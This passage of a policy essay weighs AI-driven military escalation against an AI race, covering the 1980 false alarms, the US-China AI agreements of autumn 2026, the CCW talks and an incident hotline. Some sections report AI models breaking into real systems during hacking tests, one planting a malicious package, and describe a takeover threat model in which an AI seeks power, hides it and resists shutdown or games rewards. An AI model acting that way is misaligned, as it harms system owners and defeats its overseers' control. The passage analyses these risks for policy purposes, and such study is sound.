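The American false alarms of June 1980 show how badly people can respond even when they have good information. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, officers ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters, repeatedly said that no sensor had detected anything, yet the alert lasted 33 minutes and a flying command post took off over the Pacific. Three days later, the same fault produced more false missile warnings, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

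A 47-cent computer chip caused the false alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a test message giving the number of incoming missiles, which should have been zero, but the chip inserted the digit 2 at random. Officers there could also see data directly from some of the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee anything, since the officers still gave great weight to a display of random numbers. Its thought experiment replaces those numbers with a polished assessment by an AI system. In that case, calling headquarters might not help if staff there didn't know how the system had reached its conclusion.

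A useful rule would keep at least one source of warning separate from the AI. If an AI system combines satellite and radar data into a single picture, an officer who checks that picture against the same system's summary is still relying on one source. Displaying the raw data separately would let officers make the kind of check Petrov made when he looked for missiles in the satellite's picture and found none.

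Kimball proposes keeping AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch systems and barring AI from choosing nuclear targets. The first measure would prevent an automatic launch, but a president who believed a mistaken warning could still order one. Kimball also proposes that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give the president time to discover the mistake.

### A promise nobody can check

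Outsiders have no good way to verify that people control a state's nuclear launches. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists proving a negative claim among the main challenges for AI agreements. To prove that no sensor can trigger a missile launch without a person's approval, a state would have to reveal every route from its sensors to its missiles. An enemy could use the same information to plan an attack on the state's command network. Even after revealing every route, the state could change the software the next day.

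Perimeter illustrates how little outsiders can see. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 test, but the flights looked unremarkable. Blair could explain them only after Russians talked about the system. More than 40 years later, specialists still disagree about how much of Perimeter was automatic.

A promise to keep nuclear launch decisions with people may be worth having even if nobody can check it, because states have less reason to cheat on it than on a compute limit. A government that secretly lets a computer launch its missiles gains little and risks destroying itself by accident. The main exception is a government that fears a strike on its leaders, since a secret automatic system could still retaliate after they were killed.

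The promise is most useful against the kind of automation that Schwartz and Horowitz describe. Automating launch decisions can make a threat more credible only if the rival knows about the automation, so a leader who wanted to use it for coercion would have to announce it. The announcement would publicly break the promise, so inspectors wouldn't be needed to discover the violation.

The promise can also affect decisions inside a government. An officer or engineer can cite it when objecting to an automatic launch system, and a legislature can ask how the armed forces are complying. These checks work better where the promise is written into law, as in the United States, and where officials can object without fear. They give other countries little reassurance about Russia or China.

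The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) describes human control as a modest but significant entry point for wider arms control with China. In 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a more general statement about keeping AI under human control. But a modest promise can replace a more useful one. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a machine that decides on its own to launch, though they have not formally renounced one. Few of them seem to want such a machine, so they give up little by making the promise. A president who launches because of a false AI warning would not violate the Biden–Xi statement.

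Waiting for explosions before retaliating would give much better protection against that mistake, but Russia's published doctrine allows it to act sooner. Since 2020 the doctrine has allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons when it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory or its allies. In 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that Russia probably still follows its old practice of waiting. Other governments can't verify that either, but they can make waiting easier for themselves by making sure their own weapons and communications can survive a first strike.

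## What governments agreed on in autumn 2026

The first official dialogue on AI between China and the Trump administration took shape in the summer of 2026. Asia Times cited a July Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. The talks would deal with models that could reshape military power, enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or upend labour markets. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised both governments to limit the talks to experts exchanging technical good practice, without negotiating anything, and to leave export controls alone. They also wanted each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled when the two sides' political and technical people did not match up.

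### Washington in September

On the weekend before Xi Jinping's state visit, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent also wanted an emergency hotline and a shared view of the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussion as part of that weekend's trade consultations. Both governments later referred to the "next" exchange on AI, presumably because they counted this discussion as an earlier one.

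Trump and Xi met on 24 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House's list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The dialogue therefore covers ordinary AI too, and its title does not commit either government to discussing AI far beyond human ability.

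China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), with AI seventh of the eight items. The wording on AI is almost the same as in the American list, with two differences. Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". Beijing also used "AI" throughout, although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. When a reporter asked about this on 26 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China respected the American term, which falls short of agreeing to use it, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

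Other Chinese statements go a little further. Lonergan quotes an official Chinese account of the meeting, according to which the two countries would prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and keep it under human control. Both governments had also accepted the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" as a basis for their relationship. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports Foreign Minister Wang Yi's explanation that, for China, fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". No other official statement that autumn came as close to addressing the fear of a decisive strategic advantage. But it is only Wang's interpretation of the word "fairness", and it doesn't oblige either country to do anything.

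Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that the US-China dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

In one item on the Chinese list that does not mention AI, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced faster work on this. For two navies whose uncrewed boats have just started shooting at each other, the memorandum could easily matter more than any agreement specifically about AI.

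### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent described what he expected from the next summit. He said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech.

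Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent described a new understanding to CNBC, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He summarized it in one sentence, saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

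The first promise covers every shot that an autonomous boat decides to fire, while the second covers only large operations and doesn't define "large". Later in the interview Bessent said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", so he probably meant the narrower version. Either promise would go further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than the 2024 statement's "control", because an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target still counts as involved.

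As far as its published statements show, China has not backed Bessent's account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times, but he does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's longer Korean report, Trump names super intelligence as a field for closer cooperation, alongside farm goods and energy. That report does not mention military decisions either.

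China has neither confirmed nor denied the understanding, but the idea fits what Chinese diplomats say elsewhere. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. Still, September's dispute over "super intelligence" is a reason for caution, because there too an official American text reported an agreement that Beijing then described as something less. Nine days after Trump and Xi met, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Until China describes the understanding in its own words, it is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

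It is also unclear whether the dialogue set up in September has held a session. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry for the date of the first session, and the spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for November. There seem to be no later reports of a separate meeting. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, which is how the Korean news agency Yonhap had read the September announcement. If so, the specialists have not yet begun discussing the details.

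### Geneva in November

While Trump and Xi were meeting, diplomats in Geneva were arguing about a treaty on autonomous weapons. They were at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The CCW works by consensus, so in practice every member has a veto.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the week. On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the central phrases were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the draft mandate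 was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three those words had been removed, and states adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

"Elaborate" means that governments will keep working on the instrument but have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. The instrument's content and legal status are not settled, and turning it into a binding protocol would require another consensus decision, which Russia or the United States could block.

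Løvold blames both the United States and Russia in his headline. He writes that the United States gradually weakened the text alongside Russia, both that week and at an expert meeting in September, though in his account of the last hours only Russia holds out. Either way, the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in the same week that, by Bessent's account, it agreed with China that people must be involved in major military action. The two positions are compatible, because a government can want people in charge of its weapons without wanting lawyers from other countries to decide whether they are.

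Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now pursue one outside the CCW. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines was negotiated that way, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would do little to make the strait safer.

### Which danger each item addresses

| Date | Item | Who has announced it | Danger it mainly addresses | What it would restrict |
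|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Dialogue on AI | Both governments | Either, depending on the agenda | Nothing |
| 24 September | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Either | Nothing |
| September | Planned military memorandum on crisis communication | Both governments | Escalation | Nothing known so far |
| 16 November | Tighter American controls on AI chips | The United States alone | The race, from the American side | China's access to computing power |
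| 19 November | People involved in major military actions | The United States, with no Chinese confirmation | Escalation | Military use |
| 21 November | Work on an instrument on autonomous weapons | The members of the CCW | Escalation | Military use, if states ever agree on rules |

Governments did not jointly agree to limit compute or labs, or to anything like the treaty caps that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted. The only new restriction on computing power in the table is one that the United States imposed on China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved at the summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

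If these controls work, China has less to gain by waiting, a risk that Dodge and Hochberg left out of their case for denial. Bessent himself thinks that China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right, the controls give the United States less reason to fear losing its lead, but they may alarm China.

### "Nothing to do with competition"

Bessent told CNBC that rivalry over AI would not affect the military understanding. He said that agreeing not to begin any major operation without a person had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

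He has a point in a narrow sense. The understanding doesn't slow research in either country or take away any chips. A government can keep the promise and race as hard as before, which is probably one reason two leaders who both want to win discussed the subject at all.

Requiring human review also does little military harm, as long as it covers only major operations. If an operation takes 48 hours to prepare, an hour of careful review by a general makes it about 2 per cent slower, and no rival gains much from that. But the whole battle in the strait took two minutes, so an hour's review would have lasted thirty times as long as the fighting. Requiring review there would put whichever navy complied at a real disadvantage. Bessent's claim is therefore true of decisions where speed matters least, but much less true of those that could start a flash escalation.

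The strait case also shows how a battle might stay below the threshold. Each of the thirty boats makes its own small decision, and nobody launches a "major military operation", at least until the shore battery fires at a crewed frigate. Both governments could truthfully say afterwards that they had kept the Shenzhen understanding.

Competition also affects whether a government would continue to keep its promise. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Leaders who believe this may be tempted, as Soviet planners were, to hand control of retaliation to a machine. Even if the understanding has nothing to do with competition when two presidents agree to it, competition would affect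 it five years into a race that one of them is losing.

### What the incident channel could do

The channel is in theory the most useful item of the autumn, because it could apply to both dangers, but it is also the least finished. Stan points out that the American announcement does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has said what notice each side would give.

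Events that summer had shown what an incident might look like. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model put a malicious package in a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had given too little weight to signs that their targets were real, and found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar case, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

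No government ordered any of this. But suppose one of the victims had been a Chinese electricity company, in a week when the American and Chinese navies were already facing each other. Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to the computers of a leading American AI developer, and Patell and Guest found that some of the investigators' colleagues regard such companies as an arm of the American state.

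American and Chinese specialists had described this problem shortly before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals, summarised in a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Sisson proposes that only people be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and control or important infrastructure, because the victim might be unable to tell a malfunction from an ordered attack. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the term for different degrees of automation. His third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government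 has publicly endorsed the proposals. The measures they announced include a vaguer version of the hotline, but not the red lines or the definition.

A hotline message is worth only as much as the other side's reasons to believe it. A guilty government would also say that its software had malfunctioned. Let *a* be the chance that an innocent government sends such a message in time, and *b* the chance that a guilty one sends it as a lie. Then

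odds of an accident after the message = odds before it × (*a* / *b*)

The table uses invented numbers and starts from a victim that thinks an accident and an attack equally likely.

| What arrives through the channel | *a* | *b* | Chance of an accident after a message | Chance of an accident after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare assurance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% | 25% |
| An assurance with records the victim can check | 0.8 | 0.05 | 94% | 17% |
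| A bare assurance from a government that is usually slow | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 60% |

An assurance alone helps somewhat, and checkable records help a great deal. But a prompt explanation can make matters worse, as the last row shows. It looks rehearsed if an innocent government would normally need days to agree on what to say, while a guilty one could write its excuse in advance.

This is a real concern with China. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in the same article, recalls that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer. Using the channel every month to report minor failures might help, because reports would then need less political clearance and each side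 would learn what an honest report from the other looks like.

Some people on the Chinese side seem to want such rules. The state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reports that the negotiators ran short of time in September and left the specifics to November. It says they would have to settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. It also calls for a common definition of a serious loss of control, without which the rest would be hard to apply.

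If governments used the channel regularly, it could also affect the race. In the two-country game described earlier, each government held back only if it believed that a country racing alone might lose control of its own AI and could see what the other was doing. Incident reports provide evidence about the risk of losing control and, to a small degree, about what the other country is doing. The cases of that summer became public because American companies disclosed or confirmed them, so Washington would gain most from reports about Chinese laboratories, if Beijing chose to send them.

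The two purposes conflict, though. When one side reports that a model broke into three companies on its own, the other side learns that the break-in was not an attack, which calms a crisis. But it also learns how capable the model is, which may frighten a government that already fears being left behind. Governments would be most tempted to keep quiet about the failures of the strongest models, which would also be the most useful to share.

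Governments also have to learn about an incident before they can report it. The companies know first, and a channel between two capitals does not make companies tell their governments. An enforceable duty to report dangerous behaviour during testing would be a modest limit on labs, but Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes such a duty unlikely in the United States for now.

### Confidence-building or arms control

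Lonergan, writing before the Shenzhen summit, argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's work on AI or alter the balance between the two, and nobody would verify or enforce them. Rivals take such steps voluntarily to become less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War.

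This seems right for the September agreements. A working hotline might still qualify as arms control under Schelling's broad test, since it could help two enemies avoid a war that neither wants, but even he would have asked whether anyone would answer it. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to classify. A promise not to let AI launch major operations restrains what armed forces may do, so it would count as a use restriction, and therefore as arms control, if China confirmed it and the two sides agreed on what "major" and "involved" mean. For now it has less standing than the hotline, which both governments have put in writing.

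In a November commentary in Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring a limit on labs into the talks for the first time. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could be a starting point, although comparing tests falls far short of requiring them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

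## Which danger is more likely to end in catastrophe

In autumn 2026 governments discussed escalation a lot but did not agree on any measure to slow the race for decisive advantage. Whether this was the right priority depends partly on which danger is more likely to end in catastrophe.

| Danger | What starts it | Who decides | Time to decide | Worst outcome | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
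| Preventive attack on an AI programme | Fear of lasting inferiority, or of losing a monopoly | National leaders | Weeks to years | Nuclear war | No. Iran bombed data centres in 2026, but in a war that had already begun |
| Disarming strike on a nuclear power | Belief that AI can find every launcher and submarine | National leaders | Years to prepare, minutes to carry out | Nuclear war, or one state's lasting domination | No |
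| Secret project under a compute cap | A state trains AI above the cap | Leaders of the cheating state, then its rivals | Days to months | AI that nobody controls, or a war to stop it | No such cap exists |
| Battle between automated weapons | Software misreads a movement or a target | Nobody at first, then commanders | Seconds to minutes | War between major powers, if governments retaliate | Not between rivals. Patriot killed allied airmen in 2003 |
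| Bad advice in a crisis | An AI model recommends an attack | Leaders and their staff | Hours to days | Nuclear war | In simulations |
| False nuclear warning | A faulty sensor, computer or AI assessment | Duty officers, then a head of state | Minutes | Nuclear war | Many false alarms, no launch |

No row in the table records a nuclear war, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. None of the Cold War's proxy wars grew into a war between the superpowers either. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute this to successful, "sometimes barely successful", management of a risk that stayed high throughout. They think it helped that leaders had hours to decide. Leaders would have minutes at most to respond to a false alarm or a battle between automated boats.

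### What a race puts at stake

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe three risks of racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A country that races could lose, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI, whichever country built it. Past arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new.

A country that loses an ordinary arms race can rebuild, but a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could permanently prevent it from rebuilding. How bad this would be for everyone else depends on who wins. Even an American victory might not be safe for Americans, because a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

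Losing control of AI would hurt the winner of the race as much as the loser. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they like, but a capable system may find ways to earn the reward without doing what they want. Many different aims could produce good behaviour in training, and developers can't see which one the system has learned. A wrong aim may become apparent only once the system is in use. Power, resources and protection from being switched off would help with almost any aim, so a system with the wrong one would have a reason to seek them and to hide that it was doing so. Rendall and colleagues note that current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to earn rewards and can often tell when they are being tested.

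Racing leaves less time to solve this problem and draws money and people away from safety research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the two countries to share what they learn. The least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would release such a system would be 40 per cent. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind.

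*Against racing to AGI* lists five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by AI with the wrong aims, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. These rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had a 3 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 14 per cent. But all five depend on how powerful AI gets, so they become more or less likely together, and the chance of at least one would probably be lower than 14 per cent even if each still had a 3 per cent chance.

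Some people think racing could make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays were reportedly influential in Washington, argued that a comfortable American lead would give the United States time to slow down at the critical moment and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China won't attack first and that Washington will want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

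Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know least about each other's progress. A faster race would shorten that period, and AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to their moves. But her argument depends on governments and companies being able to observe one another's progress at least roughly, which they can't do if racing makes them more secretive.

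A better reason to discount the race is that it may not be fully under way. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales. They worry that American talk of a race will start one.

### What has already gone wrong

The argument that escalation is the greater danger doesn't depend on forecasts about superintelligence. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could start a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Armed forces already use AI to pick targets and sort warnings. More countries could start a nuclear war than could gain a decisive lead in AI. India and Pakistan, for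 example, are nowhere near such a lead, but they have nuclear weapons and a disputed border.

The number of nuclear near misses depends on how they are defined, which has long been disputed. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) compares six lists of close calls. One has 20 incidents between 1956 and 1995, or one every two years. The strictest includes only cases in which somebody very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, and it has three between 1945 and 2017, or one every 24 years.

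In September, Biddle (2026) accused the technology industry in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* of being too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one that had flared up between nuclear powers. It is hard to measure how close a crisis came to war, as the disagreement among the lists shows, and one episode is little evidence of how often others will happen. But it is evidence that escalation involving AI is more than hypothetical.

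Near misses are also evidence that safeguards work. None led to a nuclear launch, often because several people or procedures stood between the error and the weapons. Automation might remove some causes of war. Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft kills nobody, so the other side has less to avenge. The fight in the strait would have killed no one if it had stopped before the missiles reached the crewed frigate.

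### What forecasters have estimated

In the spring and summer of 2024, Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The table gives the median answers.

| Event | Specialists | Superforecasters |
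|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| A state fires nuclear weapons by 2030 because it wrongly thinks it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| A state deliberately uses nuclear weapons by 2030, knowing the facts | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | 19% |
| The United States and China fight by 2030, with at least 500 deaths | 10% | 6% |

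The second and third rows roughly compare the two dangers, and the two groups disagree about which is greater. The specialists thought a launch by mistake slightly more likely than a deliberate attack, while the superforecasters thought a deliberate attack five times as likely. Neither row is specifically about AI. A nuclear strike to stop a rival's AI programme would count as deliberate, but so would one in a war over Ukraine or Kashmir.

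Learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect would not have changed the median participant's forecast of nuclear catastrophe. This fits Fearon's view that a nuclear deterrent is hard to overturn, although a strike that finds every submarine at once would require much more than easier detection.

The estimates behind these medians varied widely. The middle half of the specialists' estimates for nuclear catastrophe by 2045 ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent, and few participants came from East Asia or Eastern Europe. Older surveys also give reason for caution. In 2005 the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because an event with a 20 per cent chance should fail to happen four times in five.

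Professional forecasters on the website Metaculus did consider AI in an earlier set of forecasts, which Wehsener, Walker and colleagues published in September 2022 in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*. Their median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that the United States would build neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, into nuclear command and control by 2028, and a 15 per cent chance that China would. But the question required public evidence by 2038, so the low figures reflect expected secrecy as well as doubt that either country would do it. One forecaster, for example, saw a 60 per cent chance that the United States would do it and a 35 per cent chance that anyone would find out, which multiplies to 21 per cent. The same group put the chance of a deadly air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces before 2028 at 19 per cent.

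Most assessments of the likelihood of a preventive attack over AI use words such as "high" and "low", which can't be used in a calculation. Broader surveys of AI risk give numbers, but they don't separate war from other risks. In July, International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported a study whose respondents saw a 20 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years. A Lancet study in October, covered in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), rated the likelihood of both nuclear war and malicious use of AI as low. The two findings may not conflict, since a million deaths is a much lower threshold than extinction.

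### Ten years with invented numbers

Multiplying rough guesses can at least show which of them matter. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

For escalation, let *c* be the chance in any year of a crisis between nuclear powers, and *t* the chance that automation tips such a crisis into nuclear use. Over ten years the danger is

1 − (1 − *c* × *t*)¹⁰

With *c* at 5 per cent and *t* at 1 per cent, this comes to about 0.5 per cent.

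For the race, let *l* be the chance that one side seems close to a decisive lead at some point in the ten years, *a* the chance that the other side then attacks, and *n* the chance that the attack turns nuclear. The danger is

*l* × *a* × *n*

With values of 30, 5 and 20 per cent, this comes to 0.3 per cent. Escalation looks more dangerous, but different values could easily reverse the order.

| Change to the starting numbers | Escalation | Race |
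|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| The worried side attacks 10% of the time instead of 5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| One side is certain to seem close to a decisive lead | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Automation tips one crisis in 1,000 instead of one in 100 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| The yearly chance of a crisis is 20% instead of 5% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

We can check *c* against the surveys. Williams and colleagues asked about clashes with at least 500 deaths between India and Pakistan, and between the United States and each of China, Russia and North Korea. If we spread the median forecasts over the years to 2030 and add them up across the four pairs, we get about 7 per cent a year from the specialists and about 3 per cent from the superforecasters, so 5 per cent is reasonable. Nothing comparable exists for *t*, which also depends on what counts as a crisis. A definition loose enough to include one every two years would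 include many that automation could hardly tip into war.

The figure for the race may be a little high by 2024 standards. Extended to ten years, the forecasts of deliberate nuclear use are about 1.8 per cent for the specialists and 0.9 per cent for the superforecasters. An attack over AI would have to account for a sixth of the specialists' figure or a third of the superforecasters', which is a large share for one new motive among many old ones. But AI has advanced a long way since the participants answered, and a 30 per cent chance that one side seems close to a decisive lead may now be too low.

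Kempkey and colleagues use the same method to study how small wars might draw in great powers. They multiply the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers get involved, the chance that the conflict then escalates, and the chance that nobody calms it down. They don't calculate a numerical total. They judge only whether AI is likely to raise or lower each factor, and warn readers not to infer by how much. That restraint seems right here too, because the gap between 0.5 and 0.3 per cent is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. The calculation therefore can't show which danger is more likely to cause nuclear war.

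### Counting the dead

It is also unclear which danger would be more severe if war is the only outcome considered. A state that attacked to disarm its rival would fire many weapons at once, whereas a battle that escalated might end after one or two were fired. But a president who believed a false warning of a massive attack could also order a massive response.

Suppose a nuclear war kills 50 million people on average, whatever its cause. The starting probabilities then give 250,000 expected deaths from escalation and 150,000 from the race. Suppose also that losing control of AI would, in the worst case, kill all eight billion people. The race becomes the greater danger if it raises the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000, which would add more than 100,000 expected deaths. If the average nuclear war killed 500 million, the threshold would be one in 8,000.

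An argument that depends on a chance of one in 80,000 deserves some suspicion, because nobody can distinguish such a small probability from zero, and the same reasoning could make almost any imagined catastrophe seem the greater danger. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something as far beyond human understanding as superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, citing viruses before modern medicine.

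They have the stronger argument, because dismissing loss of control requires more confidence than the evidence allows. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human existence or that it poses none. In a survey of AI researchers the same year, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. One would not expect that from people who put the danger below one in 80,000, although wanting to slow down is not a probability estimate.

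But the comparison depends on how much of this risk comes from racing, since a single careful country might also lose control of a superintelligence. If slowing the race only postponed that loss of control, it would reduce expected deaths by much less.

The race for decisive advantage is not clearly more dangerous than escalation as a cause of war between major powers. It is probably the greater danger to humanity, though, because it can also end in a loss of control over AI that kills far more people than a war would. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible has little reason to accept this second conclusion, but it still has to deal with false alarms and armed boats.

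### How one danger feeds the other

The calculation treated the two dangers as separate, but racing affects how carefully companies test AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, found that by 2025 leading companies were describing outside tests lasting days or weeks. Two years earlier, they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage attributes part of the change to better procedures, but companies were also releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their written policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Armed forces buy AI from the same companies, so a fault missed in a hurried test can end up in a system used at a military headquarters.

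A race also pushes armed forces to automate. Rendall and colleagues think that even automated nuclear launch might appeal to a weaker state that is falling further behind.

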